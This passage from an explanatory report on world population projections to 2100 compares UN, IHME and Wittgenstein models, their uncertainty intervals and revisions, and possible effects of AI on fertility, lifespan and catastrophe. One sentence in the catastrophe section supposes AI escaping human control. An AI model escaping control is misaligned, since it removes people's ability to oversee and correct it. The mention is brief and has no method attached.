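| DR Congo | 6.6 (2013–14) | 5.5 (2023–24) | 1.1 |
| Nigeria | 5.3 (2018) | 4.8 (2023–24) | 0.9 |
| Kenya | 3.9 (2014) | 3.4 (2022) | 0.6 |
| Ghana | 4.2 (2014) | 3.9 (2022) | 0.4 |

These rates of decline are broadly what the UN's curve would suggest, though the decline was faster in Burkina Faso and slower in Ghana. The Burkina Faso result is also well below the median of 4.98 that Liu and colleagues' model gave for 2020, but within the 80 per cent interval. The decline in the Democratic Republic of the Congo matters most for the world total, because the UN and IHME differ by 185 million people on its population in 2100.

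The surveys may exaggerate the fall in fertility. Interviewers must ask a long list of health questions about each recent birth, and some save time by omitting births or recording them as earlier than they were. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner still think fertility in some African countries may already be lower than the standard figures imply.

### Will large families take over?

Even if most people go on having small families, the average could rise because the children of large families make up a growing share of each generation. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that the UN's projections leave this out. If people partly inherit their parents' tendency to have many children, through genes or upbringing, fertility will slowly climb instead of settling at a low level, and the world's population will be larger than the UN projects. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made a similar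 argument about religion in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) women in Israel have more than six children on average, and the Haredim are already about a seventh of the country's population.

We can estimate the effect for ordinary families from the generation described earlier, in which women averaged 1.8 children. Because three-child families contribute more children than one-child families, the average child in the next generation comes from a family of 2.22 children, 0.42 more than the average per woman. Studies of developed countries usually find a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.2 between people's number of siblings and their number of children. If each additional sibling raises a person's own family size by 0.2, average fertility rises by 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.08, per generation. After three generations this adds about a quarter of a child,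 as much as the gap between the UN's and IHME's world fertility rates for 2100. The effect would be somewhat larger in real populations, which have more very large families.

This estimate assumes that nothing else is lowering fertility. The same mechanism must have been at work throughout the last century, yet birth rates fell several times faster than 0.08 per generation.

A small, distinct group with very large families is a different matter. Such a group grows from one generation to the next if

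p × F ÷ 2.1 > 1

where F is the group's fertility and p is the share of its children who stay in it as adults. With six children per woman, the group needs to keep only 35 per cent of its children. With 2.6, it needs to keep 81 per cent. The table follows two invented populations in which everyone outside the group has 1.4 children and nobody joins from outside. In population A the group starts as 1 per cent of the total, has six children per woman and keeps 85 per cent of them. In population B it starts as 20 per cent, has 2.6 and keeps 60 per cent.

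| Generation | Size in A | Size in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 69 | 78 |
| 2 | 51 | 61 |
| 3 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 | 63 | 36 |

Population A eventually grows because its high-fertility group makes up more than half of it by the fourth generation. Population B shrinks permanently, even though it began with far more high-fertility families. The two are the same size after three generations, or roughly 90 years, so a projection that ended there would not show which one would later grow.

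In a 2022 reply to the selection argument, the economist Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Geruso and Spears, argued that transmission is imperfect, so high-fertility parents may have too few children who also want large families, as in population B. In ordinary families, the link between how many siblings people have and how many children they have is far too weak to produce growth. Groups like the Haredim do keep enough of their children. For them, Arenberg and colleagues argue that depopulation is likely under any model of transmission if even high-fertility groups come to want, and have, fewer children than replacement requires. After the Spike, the website of Spears and Geruso's book on depopulation, summarises this argument.

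Birth rates are falling in many high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries and found that in 46 of them, women have been having fewer children by the age of 30 than earlier generations did. The total fertility rate of India's Muslims fell from 4.4 in the early 1990s to about 2.4 in 2019–21. In Utah, where the Mormon church has its headquarters, it fell from about 2.6 in 2008 to about 1.8 in 2023. Among the Haredim it has fallen only from about 7.5 to a little over 6 in two decades, and the Amish in North America also still have very large families. No group like these has ever grown to dominate a large modern country, so it is unknown whether they can keep their birth rates and their members once they are no longer small minorities.

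Even if fertility recovers, the timing of the recovery affects population size. Population A loses more than half its people before it starts to grow. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Geruso and their co-workers found that the size at which world population could stabilise depends on when fertility begins to rise towards replacement.

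## How wide is the uncertainty once the models are compared?

Nobody can yet tell whether birth rates will stay low, so a figure for 2100 needs a range around it. The United Nations estimates a 95 per cent chance that the world will have between 9.0 and 11.4 billion people in 2100. IHME's 2020 forecast gives a 95 per cent range of 6.83 to 11.8 billion. The Wittgenstein Centre offers only scenarios, without probabilities.

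### Two intervals for 2100

IHME's interval is twice as wide as the UN's and contains all of it. The UN's interval does not even contain IHME's central figure of 8.8 billion. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped (normal), a 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so

standard deviation = (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 3.92

This gives 0.61 billion for the UN and 1.27 billion for IHME. The UN's model gives about a 1 per cent chance that the population will be as small as IHME expects, while IHME's gives roughly a 14 per cent chance that it will be as large as the UN expects. The two institutions therefore disagree about how uncertain the future population is, as well as about the most likely number.

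The intervals probably differ in width partly because the models treat random disturbances to fertility differently. The UN's equation for low-fertility countries pulls fertility back towards a long-run level, so disturbances of 0.10 per step add up to a spread of only about 0.22 children per woman. IHME uses a random walk, in which disturbances never fade and the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. With the same disturbances, fifteen five-year steps would give a spread of 0.10 × √15, or about 0.39. IHME's steps run from one generation of women to the next, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But they show that the width of an interval, like the central figure, depends on modelling assumptions.

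The UN's uncertainty also comes mostly from countries whose populations are likely to keep growing until at least 2054. For these 126 countries and areas, the UN's interval for 2100 is 7.4 to 9.7 billion, almost as wide as its interval for the whole world. For those in sub-Saharan Africa alone, it is 2.7 to 4.5 billion. The UN's interval therefore mainly reflects doubt about how fast high fertility will fall. Its model gives fairly narrow intervals for countries where fertility is already very low, although few of them have had such low rates for more than a generation.

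### What the intervals leave out

An interval from a single model measures how far the outcome could stray if the model is right, but leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. For example, IHME used different assumptions from the UN, and its forecast falls outside the UN's interval. IHME's own interval accounts for uncertainty about past data, schooling and contraception, but not for the possibility that schooling and contraception are the wrong variables.

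Errors that many countries share matter most for the world total, and the UN allows for only some of them. IHME estimates that a difference of 0.1 children per woman changes the population in 2100 by about 528 million. At that rate, if the UN's fertility projection were 0.23 too high in every low-fertility country, the world population would be 9.0 billion, the bottom of the UN's interval, instead of 10.2 billion. Forecasters disagree by more than 0.23. The UN expects an average of 1.62 children per woman in these countries, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess about 1.2 for Latin America and 1 for East Asia.

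Neither interval covers events unlike anything in the data. In *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), a chapter of the National Research Council's evaluation of past projections, the panel explains that demographers normally forecast under "business as usual" and explicitly or silently set aside catastrophes such as nuclear war. The panel also expects some major surprise over 50 or 100 years. Past surprises include the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, the development of antibiotics and the rise in death rates in the former Soviet Union.

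The panel defends this practice by arguing that plans for schools or pensions would hardly matter after a catastrophe. That is reasonable for a finance ministry but not for someone who wants to know the actual chance of a small population. If there were a 5 per cent chance of an event that halved the population by 2100, the lower limit of a 95 per cent interval centred on 9.5 billion would fall to about 4.7 billion, regardless of the fertility model.

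An interval built from the errors of earlier projections, instead of from a model, includes surprises of an ordinary size. The National Research Council built one in 2000 for the world's population in 2050. Its 95 per cent interval was 7.9 to 10.9 billion, about a third as wide as the central figure of 8.9 billion. The UN's current interval for 2100 is only about a quarter as wide as its central figure, even though it looks 76 years ahead instead of 50. This comparison suggests that the UN's interval is too narrow, although future errors could well be smaller than past ones because demographers now have better data and methods and fewer countries have high fertility.

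### The record of revisions

A forecaster's revisions also provide evidence, long before 2100. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should not be predictable, because a forecaster who expects to lower a figure next year already has reason to lower it today. The table gives the UN's central figure for 2100 in each edition since 2010, with the interval and the stated chance that the world's population would stop growing by 2100.

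| Edition | Central figure, billions | 95 per cent interval, billions | Chance that growth ends by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1 | none | none |
| 2012 | 10.9 | 9.6–12.3 (80 per cent interval) | about 30% |
| 2015 | 11.2 | 9.5–13.3 | 23% |
| 2017 | 11.2 | 9.6–13.2 | 27% |
| 2019 | 10.9 | 9.4–12.7 | 27% |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 8.9–12.4 | about 50% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 9.0–11.4 | 80% |

The interval in the 2012 row comes from *World Population Stabilization Unlikely This Century*, which Patrick Gerland, Adrian Raftery and colleagues published in *Science* in 2014. Ten years later, the UN thought that growth was very likely to end this century. Its 95 per cent interval is now narrower than the 80 per cent interval in the 2014 article.

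Each edition of the UN projections since 2015 has lowered the total. The Centre for Population's *UN World Population Projections* (2025), a note from an Australian government office, attributes the trend to fertility falling faster than the UN had expected. The UN names China as the main case and also cites slightly faster declines in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia. Fertility fell more slowly than expected in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen, which offset part of the change.

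The UN has both raised and cut its central projection for 2100, so its recent cuts don't establish that it is always too high or will keep cutting. *Human population projections*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the projection as 11.2 billion in 1992 and 9.1 billion in 2004. It was back at 11.2 billion in 2015 and 2017 and has since fallen by 1.0 billion. The six revisions since 2010 were two increases followed by four decreases, though the first decrease was tiny. A sequence this orderly could be chance, because six coin tosses switch between heads and tails at most once 19 per cent of the time.

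The size of the revisions is also compatible with the uncertainty that the UN stated at the time. A forecaster can become more certain only by learning something, and what the forecaster learns should move the central figure. For a well-calibrated forecaster,

variance at the start = variance that remains + variance of the revisions

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The interval in *Science* implies a standard deviation of about 1.05 billion, and the present one of 0.61 billion. The revisions in between should therefore have had a typical size of √(1.05² − 0.61²), or about 0.86 billion. The United Nations puts the actual change over that decade at about 0.7 billion.

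Between the UN's 2022 and 2024 projections, the implied standard deviation fell from 0.89 to 0.61 billion. A drop that large would normally come with a revision of about 0.65 billion to the central figure, which moved by only 0.2 billion. One small revision could be chance, but some of the drop in uncertainty may have come from changes in the UN's method rather than new information about births.

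The jump from 30 to 80 per cent in the chance of a peak is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 30 per cent chance each, about 30 of them will happen. About four-fifths of any events later raised to 80 per cent must happen, so at most 37 or 38 can be raised. Such a jump is therefore unusual, but it does not prove a mistake. This probability could also move easily, because the UN's central projections in the 2010s still had the population rising very slowly at the end of the century. A slightly lower path was enough to bring the peak forward to before 2100.

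A series of downward revisions can come from a forecaster who adjusts too slowly or from one who keeps receiving new evidence. A forecaster who starts at 10.9 billion, sees evidence for 9.9 billion and closes half the remaining gap in each edition will publish 10.4 billion and then about 10.2 billion. An ideal forecaster who receives two separate pieces of news about lower births could publish the same numbers. The published totals alone are not enough to tell which happened, and other producers' revisions do not help either. The Wittgenstein Centre has raised its figure while the UN has lowered its own, and their average was about 10.0 billion in 2014 and is still about 10.0 billion.

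Recent birth counts are better evidence than the run of past revisions that the next edition will be lower. In 37 countries, the counts fell 9.3 per cent short of the UN's figures. They are public, so anyone can use them to predict a lower total, unless the UN raises its figures for other countries. Such a predictable revision would be a serious fault in a forecast updated every month, but the UN revises its projections only every two or three years. In 2026 the UN Population Division's homepage still presented the key messages of the 2024 edition. The central figure of 10.2 billion is therefore best read as a forecast from mid-2024, and the birth counts are a reason to adjust it slightly downward.

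### Combining the models

Someone who does not know which model is right can give each a weight and combine them. The equation for revisions is one use of a result called the law of total variance, and another use of it gives the spread of a combined forecast:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of their central figures

The first part is the uncertainty within each model, and the second is the disagreement between them. The calculation below gives the UN and IHME equal weight and assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped.

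1. The combined mean is halfway between 10.2 and 8.8 billion, which is 9.5 billion.
2. The average of the variances is (0.61² + 1.27²) ÷ 2, or 0.99.
3. Each central figure is 0.7 billion from the mean, so the variance between them is 0.7², or 0.49.
4. The total variance is 1.48, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.2 billion.
5. The 95 per cent range is 9.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, or about 7.1 to 11.9 billion.

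The combined range is twice as wide as the UN's, and disagreement between the models accounts for a third of the variance. The next table shows the same calculation with other weights.

| Weight on the UN | Mean, billions | 95 per cent range, billions | Chance of fewer than 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.2 | 9.0–11.4 | 3% |
| 75% | 9.8 | 7.8–11.8 | 16% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 7.1–11.9 | 30% |
| 25% | 9.1 | 6.6–11.7 | 43% |
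| 0% | 8.8 | 6.3–11.3 | 57% |

The weights given to the models barely affect the upper limit, but they strongly affect the lower limit and the chance of a small population. The choice of model therefore matters much more to someone worried about a shrinking population than to someone worried about overcrowding.

The bell shape is a rough approximation. IHME's published interval extends 2.0 billion below its central figure and 3.0 billion above it, so the last row of the table is about half a billion too low at both ends. A mixture of two bell curves with different centres is also not itself a bell curve. For the equal mixture, the exact 95 per cent range is about 6.7 to 11.4 billion before allowing for IHME's lopsided shape, which would move it up again. The limits of the combined range are accurate to perhaps half a billion.

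Equal weighting is a judgement, and other weights could reasonably be chosen. The UN might deserve more weight because its data are about six years newer than IHME's and its developers have tested its fertility intervals against later births. IHME might deserve more because it was right that the UN's expectations for China were too high, and because no country whose completed fertility fell below 1.9 has yet returned to 2.1. Past accuracy cannot show which model deserves more weight, because IHME's forecast is only six years old and the models barely differ on the size of the population today.

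The result also depends on which forecasts are included. Giving a third of the weight to the Wittgenstein Centre's 9.88 billion, using the UN's spread, raises the mean to 9.6 billion and changes the range to 7.5 to 11.7 billion. But the Centre's projections are not independent of the UN's, so this nearly counts the same opinion twice. IHME's 2024 fertility forecast implies a total of roughly 8.4 billion. Using that number instead of 8.8 billion gives the equal mixture a mean of 9.3 billion and a range of about 6.7 to 11.9 billion.

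Combining models also accounts only for disagreement between existing forecasts. If every institution makes the same mistake about, say, how long people will live, that mistake adds nothing to the variance calculated with the law of total variance.

### Uncertainty by date

According to the United Nations, the three institutions' projections differ very little until about 2050 and then diverge. The UN's central projection for 2050 is 9.66 billion, as listed in *Projections by continent*, a table from INED, the French national institute for demographic research. IHME projects that the population will still be growing in 2050 and will peak at 9.73 billion in 2064, so the two projections cannot be far apart at mid-century. By 2100 they differ by 1.4 billion.

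The UN's own intervals widen in a similar way. The table below shows the ranges for 2037 and 2058 from a UN brief on *World Population Prospects 2022* (2022). The correct lower limit for 2100 is 8.9 billion. The brief prints it as 10.4 billion, apparently by mistake, since that is the report's central figure.

| Year | Years ahead | 95 per cent interval, billions | Width as a share of the midpoint |
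|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 15 | 8.8–9.1 | 3% |
| 2058 | 36 | 9.5–10.5 | 10% |
| 2100 | 78 | 8.9–12.4 | 33% |

The number of years ahead slightly more than doubles from each row to the next, but the width more than triples. The National Research Council's explanation is that for about 25 years, roughly a generation, most of the women who will have children are already alive, so a forecaster has to guess only how many children each will have. After that, the forecaster also has to guess how many mothers there will be, which depends on the first guess, so the errors multiply.

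Some demographers conclude that nobody should publish forecasts for more than about 30 years ahead. The National Research Council disagrees, arguing that users can decide when a forecast is too vague to help, as long as it comes with a fair uncertainty range. But nobody has been able to test whether the ranges on long-term forecasts are fair.

The agreement up to 2050 is also weaker than it looks. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, half a billion below the UN's 95 per cent interval for 2058. Either their forecast is wrong or that interval, which the UN describes as fairly certain, is too narrow. Births over the next ten years will do much to show which, since the forecast requires a large shortfall almost immediately.

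### From a distribution to a decision

An uncertainty interval for total population may not apply to other quantities. In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections, the highest and lowest series for 2050 differed from the middle one by about 26 per cent for people of working age and 27 per cent for people aged 65 and over, but by only 3 per cent for the ratio between the two groups. The Bureau had combined high fertility, long lives and high immigration in one series and the reverse in the other, which made both groups large or both small. The National Research Council points out that the ratio could be this certain only if errors in the two groups were almost perfectly correlated, which nobody had checked.

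Some decisions need only one point of a distribution. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, gives the example of the International Whaling Commission's limit on bowhead whale hunting by the Inuit. The limit depends on how many whales hunters can take without shrinking the population, which nobody knows exactly. Until 1991 the Commission's scientists ran a population model with high, central and low inputs and treated the spread of the results as a rough interval. They then rejected this method because it had no probabilistic meaning and could make a quota look safer than it was. Raftery and colleagues calculated a full probability distribution, and the Commission adopted its 5th percentile as the upper limit for the quota, to keep the risk of decline below 5 per cent. Almost everyone involved ignored the middle of the distribution. Over the following ten years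 the whale population grew substantially and the hunt continued.

Climate policy has used the whole distribution of projected populations to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in money, that one additional tonne of carbon dioxide does to everyone over all later years. Because the gas stays in the air for centuries, economists need population projections that go far beyond 2100. Raftery and his colleague Hana Ševčíková extended the UN's method to 2300, and a panel of demographers reviewed the results. In their middle projection, the world's population peaks at around 11 billion early in the 22nd century and then declines. Their range for 2300 is about 2 billion to about 26 billion people.

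Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, including Raftery and Ševčíková, used these projections in a calculation with four main steps, published in *Nature* in 2022 as *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*.

1. Draw one possible path to 2300 for population, together with one for income and one for emissions.
2. Use a climate model to calculate the warming on that path, then the damage to health, farming, energy use and coasts.
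3. Add one tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020, repeat the calculation, and convert the extra damage into present-day money.
4. Repeat all of this 10,000 times with new draws, and average the results.

The average was $185 per tonne, and 90% of the results fell between $44 and $413. The US government's figure at the time was $51. Deaths from heat and losses in farming accounted for about $174 of the average, and both depend on how many people are alive. Population is only one source of the spread, alongside the climate's response, the damage estimates and the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today.

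Using only the central population path would give a different estimate of expected damage from using the full distribution whenever damage is not proportional to population. Suppose that damage grows with the square of population, because more people emit more and more people are harmed, and that 3, 8 and 19 billion people are equally likely. The average population is 10 billion, and its square is 100. The average of the three squares is (9 + 64 + 361) ÷ 3, or about 145. A calculation that used only the average population would underestimate the expected damage by almost a third. This error grows as the distribution widens, so it matters far more for 2300 than for 2100.

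The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar estimate of $190 in 2023, using the same population projections. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon and withdrew its guidance. The population projections date from 2021, so they do not include the UN's last two downward revisions. They also keep the UN's assumption that very low fertility recovers, and the effect of that assumption has much more time to compound over 300 years.

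## Could AI itself change the number of people?

The models behind these projections extrapolate from past trends, and none of them includes AI. AI could make the projections wrong by changing how many children people have, lengthening lives or causing a catastrophe. There is more evidence about the effect on births than about the other two, although most of it comes from studies of industrial robots and smartphones.

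### Jobs and marriage

People who lose work to a machine may find it harder to marry or to afford children. *Robots, marriageable men, family, and fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) compares US regions with more and less exposure to industrial robots. Where exposure was higher, men's advantage over women in income and employment shrank, and more couples divorced or lived together unmarried. Married women had fewer children and unmarried women had more, so the overall fertility rate did not change.

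AI may not have the same effect. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that when factory jobs disappeared, a rise in teenage births sometimes offset the fall in other births. She thinks a similar offset is less likely now because teenage births have since dropped sharply. AI also affects different workers. She cites an IMF report in which women and educated workers were more likely to hold jobs highly exposed to AI, though many of those jobs also stand to gain from it. Her essay reviews existing research and has no new birth data, and she considers the overall effect on fertility ambiguous.

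A theoretical model published in June 2026, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), gives a small positive effect. In the model, households choose how much to work, how much to save and how many children to have. AI raises wages, and better-off households have slightly more children. The result depends on how easily firms can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase AI per worker when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. In the baseline model, wages and fertility rise as long as

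σ < 1 ÷ α

where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.33, the threshold is about 3. The paper treats a higher elasticity as empirically implausible. But estimates of σ can come only from technology that already exists, and an AI system that could do nearly any job would have a much higher value. The sign of the effect on births therefore depends on how far AI becomes a substitute for workers.

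### The time and money that children take

AI could also make raising children less work. Adserà reports a 2023 survey in which Vili Lehdonvirta and his co-workers asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK about 17 household tasks. On average, the researchers expected that within ten years machines could take over 39 per cent of the time spent on these tasks, with 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for caregiving. A parent who spends 20 hours a week on each would then save about 14 hours. These are guesses by AI specialists, and parents may not trust a machine with a child.

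People might not spend the saved time on children either. Household appliances greatly reduced women's housework in the 20th century, which led more women to take paid jobs. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) review the research and conclude that costs explain less of the decline than "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. If they are right, cheaper childcare would help mainly people who already want children. The small effect of Spain's birth payments is consistent with this.

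Some people who want children cannot have them. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey to compare generations of American women at the same ages. The desire for children had fallen sharply, but only in the youngest generation, Gen Z. Medical difficulty in having children had increased in every generation since the baby boomers.

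AI is already used to treat infertility. The Washington Examiner's *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing* reports that a Columbia University clinic announced the first pregnancy from a method in which an algorithm finds sperm cells that the human eye misses. But in vitro fertilisation (IVF) accounts for only about 2 per cent of US births, according to National Geographic. If AI tripled the number of IVF births, and none of the extra children would have been born otherwise, births would rise by 4 per cent, which would raise a TFR of 1.60 to about 1.66. Better treatment might also encourage people to wait longer before trying to have children, which would cancel some of the gain.

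### Smartphones as a precedent

The smartphone is probably the closest precedent for AI's effect on social life. Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the phone company AT&T from June 2007 to February 2011, so people without AT&T coverage could not easily use one. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) used this as a natural experiment, comparing births in 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 per cent of people with births in 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10 per cent.

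The two groups of counties were very different, with 66 per cent of people living in urban areas in the average AT&T county and 28 per cent in the comparison counties. Myers and Hooper therefore gave more weight to the comparison counties that most resembled the AT&T ones. They used two methods, one matching counties on their characteristics and the other on their earlier birth rates.

They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller reductions at older ages. They find no effect for Black women. Across all women aged 15 to 44, the iPhone explains 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

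The 2008 recession fell in the same years and could have produced a similar pattern if it hit towns harder than the countryside. To check for this, Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis with the coverage of Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), they add that births in those companies' areas began to fall once the companies also sold smartphones. The check makes a recession effect unlikely, though differences between AT&T's territory and its rivals' could still matter.

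The experiment provides much weaker evidence about completed fertility. It covers only four years, and the largest effects are among teenagers, who may have had their children later. The women who were 15 to 19 in those years will not reach 45 until between 2033 and 2041. Myers says in NPR's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) that phones may go on affecting fertility for years, but that nobody yet knows. The US evidence fits Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's view that smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it, since smartphones account for a third to a half of the four-year fall and other causes account for the rest.

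If AI had a similar effect and permanently reduced fertility by 5 per cent, which is near the middle of the range for women in their early twenties, a TFR of 1.6 would fall by 0.08. Based on IHME's estimate of how strongly the world total responds to fertility, there would then be about 420 million fewer people in 2100.

### AI companions and dating

AI could lower birth rates by replacing human partners. Myers and Hooper examined national surveys and found changes in behaviour consistent with iPhones reducing time spent with other people, increasing pornography use and making sex less frequent. A chatbot that acts as a romantic partner could plausibly do the same. The medical publisher EMJ, summarising research presented at a 2026 conference, concludes that AI relationships can have direct implications for fertility rates. That remains a conjecture until someone compares births among people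 who use AI companions with births among similar people who don't.

Software can also bring couples together. Adserà cites a German study in which highly educated women who met partners online had higher marriage rates, while those who met partners offline had lower ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* sets out an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario and concludes that AI is more likely to lower birth rates. The Institute campaigns for marriage and family life, and this conclusion is an opinion rather than a forecast from data.

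### Longer lives

The UN's projections assume slow, steady gains in life expectancy and no medical breakthrough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He based this on how fast AI might do research, not on any treatment that has already lengthened lives, so it too is conjecture.

The table below shows what such a gain would do on the invented island, where women have 1.8 children each and nobody lives past 90. Suppose that from year 0 everyone who reaches 60 lives to 150. In the second column, births stay as they were. In the last column, medicine also lengthens the childbearing years, and women who live to 60 have another 0.4 children each on average.

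| Year | Lives end by 90 | Lives end at 150 | Lives end at 150, with later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 2,315 | 2,615 | 2,721 |
| 60 | 2,263 | 3,123 | 3,452 |
| 90 | 1,969 | 3,249 | 3,880 |
| 120 | 1,684 | 3,054 | 4,048 |
| 150 | 1,440 | 2,645 | 4,056 |
| 180 | 1,231 | 2,261 | 4,052 |

Sixty extra years of life move the island's population peak from year 30 to year 90 and make it 40 per cent higher. The decline then resumes at its old pace of 14.5 per cent per generation, because each generation is still smaller than the one before. If women also have more children later in life, bringing the average to about 2.1 each, the population levels off. A longer fertile life is not enough by itself, because women might have the same number of children later rather than more. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, longer lives lower fertility because households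 change how they divide their time and how much they save.

Postponing deaths can still greatly change a projection that stops at 2100. In the Wittgenstein Centre's medium scenario, about 4.8 billion people die between 2050 and 2100, assuming that deaths rise steadily. Halving that number would leave 2.4 billion more people alive in 2100, for a total of about 12.3 billion, well above the top of the UN's interval. IHME's remark that mortality has almost no effect on population applies to improvements of the usual size.

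### Catastrophe

AI could also raise death rates, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often such events happen, so the available probabilities are opinions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because it includes outcomes in which people lose power but may not die.

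A small probability of extinction changes some numbers in a projection much more than others. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, and the UN's distribution is right if extinction does not happen. The average projected population for 2100 falls from 10.2 to 9.7 billion, and the median only from 10.20 to 10.16 billion. The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval drops from 9.0 billion to zero, as it would for any probability of extinction above 2.5 per cent. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a central figure about whether a forecaster considered catastrophe.

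### The UN's 2026 session on technology

The UN had a chance to consider these possibilities in April 2026, when its Commission on Population and Development met for a week on population, technology and research. Member states could not agree on a resolution, so the Commission reached no conclusion about AI. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, Zéphyrin Maniratanga of Burundi, later reported that participants saw AI as a way to speed up development and worried that unequal access would widen existing inequalities. In its closing *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union regretted the failure to agree, especially on women's rights and reproductive health.

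The preparatory work for the session treated AI mainly as a tool. The UN Population Division's ten key messages, in UN DESA's *Population, technology and research in the context of sustainable development* (2026), cover AI in population statistics, diagnosis and city management, and note that only 15 per cent of the world's people have access to it. At the expert meetings described in UN DESA's *United Nations expert consultation series on population, technology and research* (2025), one speaker proposed using AI to detect frailty early in old people. The key messages do not discuss whether AI could change population size, even though the Population Division also produces the UN's projections.

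### Reading a figure for 2100

A projection for 2100 is therefore conditional. The UN's 10.2 billion, its interval and its 80 per cent chance of a peak this century all assume that births and deaths will go on changing roughly as they have since 1950. Someone who doubts this can adjust the stated confidence:

chance that the 95 per cent interval contains the outcome = p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that AI causes no large break with the past, and c is the probability that the population falls inside the interval if AI does cause one. With illustrative values of 0.7 for p and 0.3 for c, the interval would contain the outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

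The condition leaves room for some effects of AI. Past birth rates already reflect the contraceptive pill, television and the smartphone, so the models allow for some disruption by new technology. They allow less for a technology that reaches every continent at the same time.

The condition matters for nearer dates too. A change in birth rates takes decades to have much effect on the total, but a change in death rates can act sooner because it affects people who are already alive. Halving deaths from 2040 onwards would add about 0.7 billion people by 2058, enough to move the total from the middle of the UN's 2022 interval for that year to above its upper limit.

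## How many workers will there be, and how much depends on AI?

Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2045 is already alive, so forecasting that year's potential workers does not require guessing future births. This makes the supply of workers one of the more predictable parts of a population projection for the next two decades. Later in the century, the supply of workers depends on birth rates as much as total population does, and by then AI may have changed how many workers an economy needs.

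### How much is already settled

Demographers usually define the working-age population as people aged 20 to 64, though some sources start at 15. The table shows what share of that age group will have been born after 2026.

| Year | Working ages not yet born | Share of the 45 ages |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | none | 0% |
| 2050 | 20 to 23 | 9% |
| 2060 | 20 to 33 | 31% |
| 2070 | 20 to 43 | 53% |
| 2080 | 20 to 53 | 76% |
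| 2100 | 20 to 64 | 100% |

If births from now on were 10 per cent below forecast, the working-age population would be less than 1 per cent smaller than forecast in 2050 and about 5 per cent smaller in 2070. By 2100 it would be more than 10 per cent smaller, because some of the missing children would have become mothers.

Projections can miscount even people who are already alive. The recent shortfall of 9.3 per cent in births across 37 countries will reach their labour markets in the 2040s, and projections made in 2024 do not allow for it. Migration matters more for some countries. The United Nations calculates that without immigration the US population would be 13 per cent smaller in 2054 and 36 per cent smaller in 2100. Participation, the share of people who work or look for work, is also uncertain, because governments can change retirement ages and childcare.

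### Workers in 2050 and 2100

The world's working-age population is still growing. The Globalist's *The Global War for Talent* (2024) projects that the number of people aged 15 to 64 will reach 6 billion in the 2040s and peak at just under 6.3 billion around 2070, more than a decade before the UN's projected peak in total population.

China and India have almost equal working-age populations today. World Trade Scanner's *India vs. China Working Age Populations (2024–2050)* (2025) reports that India will gain 144 million working-age people by 2050, or 14.5 per cent, while China will lose 239 million, or 24 per cent. Those percentages imply about 1 billion working-age people in each country now, which fits the definition of working age as 15 to 64.

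The Lancet's *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020) gives projections from IHME's reference scenario. Between 2017 and 2100, the population aged 20 to 64 falls from 950 million to 357 million in China and from 762 million to 578 million in India, while Nigeria's grows from 86 million to 458 million. Of the world's 8.8 billion people in 2100, 2.37 billion are over 65 and 1.7 billion are under 20, which leaves about 4.7 billion of working age.

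The table sets these figures beside the UN's medium variant. The last column is an estimate that applies the working-age share of the population in IHME's forecast to the UN's total for 2100. The sub-Saharan figures for 2100 use Nigeria's share, 58 per cent, for the whole region. The 2050 figures for sub-Saharan Africa and the old-age ratios are approximate.

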